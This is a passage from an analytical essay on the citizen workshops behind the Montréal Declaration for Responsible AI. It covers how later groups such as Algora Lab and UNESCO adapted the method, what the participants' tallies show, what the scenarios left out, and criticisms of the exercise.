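In June 2018 the organisers said they were working towards a reusable facilitation kit, which they might publish as open source at the end of the process. They also planned to develop a serious board game about AI ethics and test it in later workshops. Neither seems to have appeared in that form. The Montréal Declaration's *Toolkit*, a web page of resources for applying the principles, includes neither a board game nor a kit from the 2018 workshops. Anyone who wanted to repeat a workshop could still reconstruct much of it from the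 timetables and five full stories in the June report.

Other people did most of the later adapting, especially Algora Lab, the research group of Abrassart's co-director Dilhac. According to the Montréal Declaration's *Initiatives linked to the Declaration*, the lab designed a deliberation guide with Obvia, a Quebec research network on the social effects of AI, and in partnership with the Canadian research organisation CIFAR.

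Algora Lab's guide, *Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, has much the same purpose as the participant booklet, but is for people anywhere who want to organise their own discussion. It has a plain introduction to AI, boxed definitions, a list of risks and seven kinds of measure, from legislation and audits to training and technical solutions. The team acknowledges that the guide is "culturally tinted" and will need adapting to other places.

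The guide also distinguishes between consultation, deliberation and co-construction. Consultation collects opinions that people already hold. In deliberation, participants exchange arguments to work towards a collective decision, and they may change their minds. Co-construction involves citizens in the whole process, from having ideas to creating something from them. By this definition, the 2018 workshops were only partly co-construction, because a committee had drafted the principles and the team had written the stories before the public arrived.

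The toolkit for schools and colleges is the closest thing to the promised kit. According to the Montréal Declaration's *Integrating the Ethics of AI in Higher Education*, it combines basic concepts, the co-construction method, scenarios about the future and a facilitation guide for teachers. It grew out of a project that Algora Lab ran with Collège Rosemont in Montreal in 2020 and 2021. The project brought awareness-raising and deliberation activities to 200 Quebec institutions but trained only about 30 teachers. Most of the institutions cannot have had a trained teacher of their own, so a written guide was a sensible follow-up.

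### UNESCO's version

The largest reuse came in 2020, when UNESCO was preparing a recommendation on the ethics of AI. In May, an expert group published a draft with 58 policy recommendations. Algora Lab then organised a public deliberation on it, mostly online because of the pandemic. Within two months, 611 people from 54 countries took part, according to *Le dialogue inclusif sur l'éthique de l'IA* (Noiseau, Lanteigne et al., 2021). Several members of the team, including Noiseau, Dilhac and the roboticist Vincent Mai, had worked on the Montreal workshops. Abrassart is not one of the article's seven authors.

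A facilitators' guide for these sessions, also called *Responsible Artificial Intelligence* (2020), divides a workshop of two hours and 45 minutes into five steps:

1. For 15 minutes, participants introduce themselves and say which AI invention would improve their daily life.
2. For 30 minutes, they work on a scenario, which the facilitator reads aloud. They note issues alone for five minutes, share them on a virtual board of sticky notes, and choose three priorities.
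3. For another 30 minutes, they rate UNESCO's draft recommendations on that theme as more or less relevant, sufficient and applicable to the case in the story.
4. For an hour, they criticise, correct, extend or rewrite the recommendations.
5. For the last ten minutes, the facilitator sums up.

Two ten-minute breaks make up the rest of the time. The first half is close to the Montreal method, but the second half omits the front page and the step of working back from the future. In Montreal, participants used a story to think up measures, whereas here they started with measures that experts had already written and used a story to test them. UNESCO could therefore match each comment to a particular passage. Participants could still propose something new.

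In a session for Indigenous people from several countries, participants described UNESCO's process as tokenistic, meaning that it included them only superficially. They felt that others had already set the agenda and the results, and they disliked being consulted near the end. Noiseau and colleagues largely accept the criticism and acknowledge that the experts wrote the draft without first consulting Indigenous peoples. A better workshop could not have fixed this, because the workshops started too late.

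Of the 611 participants, 287 attended the 37 workshops, with about eight people in each. The other 324, just over half, joined 11 "délibinaires", a cross between a deliberation and a webinar. Each had about 30 people and lasted about two hours. Noiseau and colleagues concede that this format lets people express opinions but leaves too little time to form or change them together. The format was closer to consultation than to deliberation, as the guide defines them.

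In other respects, the team improved on the Montreal model. It trained local facilitators who spoke the participants' language and knew their customs, commissioned an illustration for each scenario, and held some sessions only for women and non-binary people, or only for Mi'kmaq participants. It also asked facilitators to report positions that participants could not reconcile, whereas the Montreal organisers had counted only what participants at a table agreed on.

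### Abrassart returns to the library

In recent work with Marie D. Martel, his co-author on the 2015 library article, Abrassart takes the method back to public libraries. The subject is now "eco-digital literacy", an understanding of how digital technology and AI affect the environment. Obvia's *Deploying eco-digital literacy in Quebec* sets out a plan for ten pilot workshops in 2024-2025, in which citizens would discuss scenarios of digital sobriety, or restrained use of technology, in Quebec in 2050.

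Abrassart and Martel presented the approach in an Obvia webinar on 12 March 2025. Nantel (2025), in *Participation publique dans les projets d’IA et de numérique*, quotes Abrassart, who still describes foresight as "a sort of detour through the future". The steps are the same as in 2018. He recommends foresight for complex subjects with uncertain consequences, especially with non-experts.

The date, however, has moved from seven years ahead to about 25. A distant date suits a subject such as the environment, where changes to infrastructure and habits take decades. But participants can't check the story as easily against the schools and streets they know. A sixth-grade teacher in 2018 could imagine herself in Carmen's classroom in 2025, but few of today's teachers will still be teaching in 2050.

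## How did the scenarios shape the discussion, and what did they leave out?

At the winter 2018 workshops, the organisers asked each of 45 tables to agree on two or three ethical issues that Quebec should deal with by 2025. They sorted the answers under the seven principles of the preliminary Declaration and published the tally by sector, so readers can roughly check whether the scenarios steered the participants.

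### What the tables chose

Université de Montréal counted an issue only where a table had settled on it by consensus. Each figure below is a number of tables.

| Principle | Education (9) | Policing and justice (8) | Work (5) | Health (12) | Smart city (11) | All (45) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | 6 | 5 | 3 | 10 | 5 | 29 |
| Autonomy | 7 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 9 | 26 |
| Privacy | 6 | 5 | 1 | 9 | 4 | 25 |
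| Well-being | 6 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 5 | 23 |
| Knowledge | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 21 |
| Justice | 6 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 23 (printed as 21) |
| Democracy | 1 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 7 | 16 |

The sector figures for justice add up to 23, so either one of them or the printed total is wrong. Even without this error, the ranking would not mean much. One issue could count under several principles, so the choices come to 163, or about 3.6 principles per table. In education, six of the seven principles were each chosen by six or seven of the nine tables, so their counts barely differ.

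Participants used "autonomy" to mean the freedom to decide against an AI's advice and the freedom to avoid such tools altogether without becoming an outcast. At the tables on policing and justice, they took "responsibility" to mean that a human should answer for a decision, and they saw that this is difficult if nobody can trace what information the algorithm used.

The tables also agreed on 190 proposals. The three most common kinds were legal measures (from 34 tables), training (29), and new or existing bodies (26). Each kind came up in every sector, though in education only one table in nine proposed a body. These are Université de Montréal's own figures, and they contradict its statement that all the tables, whatever the sector, settled on laws, training for everyone, and independent bodies to oversee AI.

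Inventive proposals included a public board for connected objects, modelled on Quebec's rental board, which would set prices and certify that the data belong to the user. Participants at a table on driverless cars wanted a public insurance corporation for AI, and those at a table on the smart fridge wanted to nationalise AI and make programmers civil servants.

The full report, Déclaration de Montréal (2018), repeats both the tally, including the doubtful 21, and the claim that all tables agreed. It adds a thematic analysis of everything the participants discussed, whether or not they made it a priority. The team coded the discussions with NVivo, a text-analysis program, and arrived at twelve overlapping categories. Some of these, such as consent, stress and the environment, have no principle of their own among the original seven.

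The team also drew a political conclusion: the Quebecers who took part wanted the state to govern AI, since few tables proposed incentives for companies, insurance schemes or contracts. The wording of the task may have contributed to this. In the programme for the full-day workshops, the examples of a recommendation were regulations, sector codes, labels, public policies and research programmes, with no mention of incentives. Still, examples of this kind had limited force. Only nine tables proposed research, which was on the list, while 29 proposed training, which was not. (The participant booklet had its own examples of instruments.)

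### Who was at the tables

Most participants had post-secondary education and were aged 19 to 34. Université de Montréal's chart shows near parity between men and women, but it covers only 227 of the 500 or more participants the organisers counted. The organisers recruited through university faculties, research centres and their networks, and through social media. The individual libraries' efforts worked best for recruiting the general public.

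One participant accepted the robot nurse in one of the stories but complained that the 80-year-old grandmother had no part in the deliberation. A group that discusses her care without her can overlook what she wants.

The café at the Maison d'Haïti suggests how much a discussion can depend on who takes part. Other groups that worked on the smart fridge talked about insurers, data ownership, standard profiles of behaviour and independent audits. The pupils and retired people at the café talked about the affection that goes into cooking, whether a meal planned by a machine is authentic, and whether people lose a social skill. Université de Montréal describes such participants as eager to join public debates but rarely invited.

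The format was also looser, so the new issues may have come up as much because of the format as because of who took part. Both explanations point to a weakness in the standard workshop, where participants were mostly young and well educated and worked from a detailed plot to produce a poster with three boxes.

### Did the stories plant their own issues?

The organisers named an example issue for each of the five stories they printed in full. They did not compare these with the issues the tables chose, but the published figures allow this comparison. If the stories strongly influenced the choice, tables in a sector should have picked that sector's example issue more often than tables in other sectors did.

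| Sector | Example issue in the printed story | Tables in the sector that chose it | Tables in other sectors that chose it | Most frequent choice in the sector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Justice | 5 of 5 | 18 of 40 | Justice (5) |
| Health | Privacy | 9 of 12 | 16 of 33 | Responsibility (10) |
| Education | Privacy | 6 of 9 | 19 of 36 | Autonomy (7) |
| Policing and justice | Autonomy | 3 of 8 | 23 of 37 | Responsibility, privacy, knowledge (5 each) |
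| Policing and justice | Knowledge | 5 of 8 | 16 of 37 | As above |
| Smart city | Justice | 4 of 11 | 19 of 34 | Autonomy (9) |

The match is good for work and health but slight for education. For policing and justice, the two example issues point in opposite directions. Groups discussing the smart city chose justice less often than groups discussing other sectors. The organisers had also tried hardest to change the usual framing in the smart city sector, by writing a story about sharing the street.

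These figures are weak evidence of how the scenarios shaped the discussion. Each sector had several stories, and the tally combines them. Participants who discussed a smart fridge or a toy had little reason to think about who gets to use the street, and their tables may account for most of the nine votes for autonomy. There was also no control group, and medical records make people think of privacy, and layoffs make them think of fairness, with or without a story. The organisers published the example issues in June, alongside the results, so they may have picked the examples after hearing the discussions. A proper test would give several tables differently written stories about the same technology and compare their priorities.

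The seven principles probably shaped the discussion more than any scenario's plot did. Every participant had them in the booklet, people at each table grouped their sticky notes under them, and the organisers used them to count the results. The tally had no row for issues outside the seven, however often participants raised them.

### What the participants added

In June, Université de Montréal separately listed the issues that might justify new principles. The most important was AI's environmental impact. One participant said people forget about it, and mentioned the energy and space needed to store ever more data. The organisers also suggested splitting justice into two principles, because participants at some tables had used the word to mean diversity and freedom from bias, while others had meant a fair distribution of benefits. Worries about trust, reliability and hacking pointed to a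 principle of prudence, and the demand for decisions that people can understand and check pointed to a principle of transparency.

The final text has ten principles: well-being, respect for autonomy, protection of privacy and intimacy, solidarity, democratic participation, equity, diversity and inclusion, prudence, responsibility, and sustainable development. They include most of the June suggestions.

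| Suggestion from the workshops | Place in the final Declaration |
|---|---|
| Environment | The principle of sustainable development |
| Diversity | The principle of diversity and inclusion |
| Equity or social justice | The principle of equity |
| Prudence, including security | The principle of prudence |
| Transparency | No principle of its own, but several clauses under democratic participation |
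| "Agency", a person's power to change course | No principle of its own, but a clause against fixing identities through past data |

The last suggestion came from a workshop on policing and justice, where participants objected that an algorithm has a "static" view of people. Knowledge, one of the original seven, is no longer a separate principle, and digital literacy and critical thinking are now part of autonomy. Solidarity is new and was not on the June list, but it addresses a worry participants raised in every sector, the loss of human contact. Under one of its clauses, AI should not replace people in tasks that need a good human relationship, which would cover the cooks of the Maison d'Haïti as well as nurses.

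It is hard to say how far the participants caused these changes, because eighteen scholars and research managers, this time including Abrassart, wrote the final text. The environment is the clearest case. The thematic analysis gives it one sentence and one quotation, while the final principle has four clauses, on energy use and greenhouse gases over the equipment's whole life, electronic waste, biodiversity, and support for ecologically responsible AI. The glossary also explains the rebound effect. The workshops put the subject on the agenda, and the autumn sessions returned to it, but much of the detail probably came from the scholars.

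The influence is easier to see in the principle of responsibility. Most participants insisted that AI must remain a tool and that a human must have the last word. As one of them put it, "AI proposes, humans dispose". The final Declaration accordingly says that humans must make the final decision on anything that affects a person's life, quality of life or reputation. The slightly more than 80 people who filled in the online questionnaire came to the same conclusion without attending a briefing for it, so the view may not have come only from the organisers, who already regarded AI as a set of tools and had briefed the participants on that basis.

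### What the stories left out

The organisers' June list of neglected subjects included the environment, democracy and the media, which the Paris stories later took up in part. It also included arts and culture, the use of algorithms to predict court rulings, and security, which covered autonomous weapons, cyberattacks and the misuse of AI. None of the three Paris stories was about weapons, but the online questionnaire asked about them, and nearly all respondents agreed that an autonomous weapon should never kill a human being. The final Declaration is less strict, since it requires only that a human being make the decision to kill.

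The scenarios also left out AI that can do many different things and the possibility that people might lose control of it. The organisers gave this omission less attention. Université de Montréal observes that most people still associate AI with threatening, versatile machines that plan to get rid of humanity, and contrasts these with the ordinary algorithms that recommend music or sort search results. It concludes that intelligent machines "remain tools" for well-defined tasks. According to the introduction to the June report, a machine able to reflect on its own ends would be a far more serious problem for humanity than the problems of the time, but not in the short or medium term.

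This was a defensible choice in 2018. Chatbots were then recognizable as machines within a few minutes, and a workshop that had to propose measures for 2020 could do more about school software than about a machine with its own goals. But in the actual 2025, people were using the same chatbot to write essays, ask about symptoms, draft contracts and keep themselves company, and companies had begun to let such systems carry out long computer tasks with little supervision. None of the eighteen winter stories was about such a system.

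The difference affects which remedies work. In the AlterEgo story, a school board chooses the system and a teacher hands out the bracelets on the first day of term, so the institution can refuse, set conditions or train its staff first. Nearly all the organisations in the stories likewise bring in a particular system for a particular purpose. With a general-purpose chatbot, pupils bring it into the classroom on their phones and the school finds out afterwards. The certificates and professional codes that participants proposed suited the situation in the stories, but it is much easier to write a certificate for a medical robot than for a program that gives medical advice among many other things.

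The final Declaration has the same limitation. Its glossary defines a reliable system as one that performs, as expected, the task it was designed for. This works for a system that reads X-rays but is hard to apply to one with no single task. The first version of the autonomy principle also called for responsible control over the autonomy of computer systems. The final version drops this and is about people's control over their own lives. The closest replacement is a clause under the democratic participation principle, which requires that people be able to check at all times that AI systems are doing what they were programmed for and what they are used for.

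Other clauses in the Declaration are written in general terms, so they apply directly to the chatbots and synthetic media of 2025 and 2026, which the story writers had not described. These clauses require that users can easily tell whether they are talking to a machine, warn against systems that create dependence by capturing attention or imitating human appearance, and forbid imitating a person's voice or looks to damage a reputation or manipulate others.

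### Objections to the exercise

Much of the published analysis of the workshops comes from people who helped run them. Nathalie Voarino, for example, was scientific coordinator, and Camille Vézy assisted her and helped write the June report. Outside researchers have written little about the Declaration. Raso (2024), in *Responsible AI*, reports a literature review that found five articles on it from the humanities and social sciences, one from computer science and none by legal scholars.

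Jennifer Raso, who teaches law at McGill University, uses the Declaration as her main example of a movement that tries to govern AI through voluntary principles. She argues that this movement depends on two misleading divisions. One separates artificial from natural intelligence, and so treats software as separate from the officials, institutions and members of the public who produce decisions with it. The other separates AI's future effects from its present and past ones, which she says makes the harms look futuristic, although governments have long used algorithms and new systems draw on the records of old ones. She points to digital projects that wrongly deny people benefits or burden them with debts, and to the concern that Canadian immigration authorities use facial recognition to undermine the status of refugees from East Africa. She wants responsibility to extend beyond developers,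 and more disciplines to learn from what algorithms have already done.

She is criticizing the Declaration, but the second point applies especially to stories set in 2025. None of the five printed stories mentions a real case of harm. Participants discussed an invented risk score for Sylvia when some courts in the United States were already using such scores on real defendants. A dossier on one of those cases would have given them evidence about errors, appeals and who is harmed, which a writer cannot supply by imagination.

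The organisers have a partial answer. The June report traces decision algorithms back to the 1950s, with examples such as emergency triage and the prediction of heart attacks, and notes that the questions of blame and of who makes the final decision are just as old. Their method also had participants work back from 2025 to measures for 2018-2020. Participants themselves warned that AI could reinforce existing discrimination, or that a court system trained on its own rulings would keep repeating them. The glossary of the final Declaration includes a similar warning, that training data can perpetuate old ways of organising things. This shows awareness of the past, but it does not replace evidence from people whom an algorithm had already harmed.

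Several participants and observers had the more basic objection that the project took a technological view of society, treating technology as the way to organise social life and social problems as technical ones. They asked whether writing ethical rules for the development of AI amounted to endorsing it. Others doubted that public institutions could or would regulate such a profitable industry. In one of the fifteen written submissions, Ariane Quintal, Matthew Sample and Eric Racine warned that the Declaration might drift towards technocracy and away from real democracy.

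Université de Montréal conceded to critics that past experience gave people reason to distrust new technologies and their promoters. But it argued that criticism alone would neither stop nor redirect innovation, so critics should join the deliberation and help steer it. This argument assumes that AI will advance whatever people decide, which is part of what the critics dispute. The Montreal table on a logistics firm's restructuring had rejected this sense of inevitability.

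The design of the workshops also favoured acceptance of AI. In the library cafés, participants were asked to imagine a front page about an important initiative for the "responsible deployment" of AI in Quebec, which presupposes deployment. They could still reject AI, however. The opening talk on Melody, the medical chatbot, drew on an analysis in which the organisers asked whether society should build such a program at all or train more doctors instead. Some participants proposed a moratorium, and others pointed out that AI is not necessarily desirable. But the organisers listed the moratorium as one of several examples of legal measures, and the tally does not show how many tables would have supported it.
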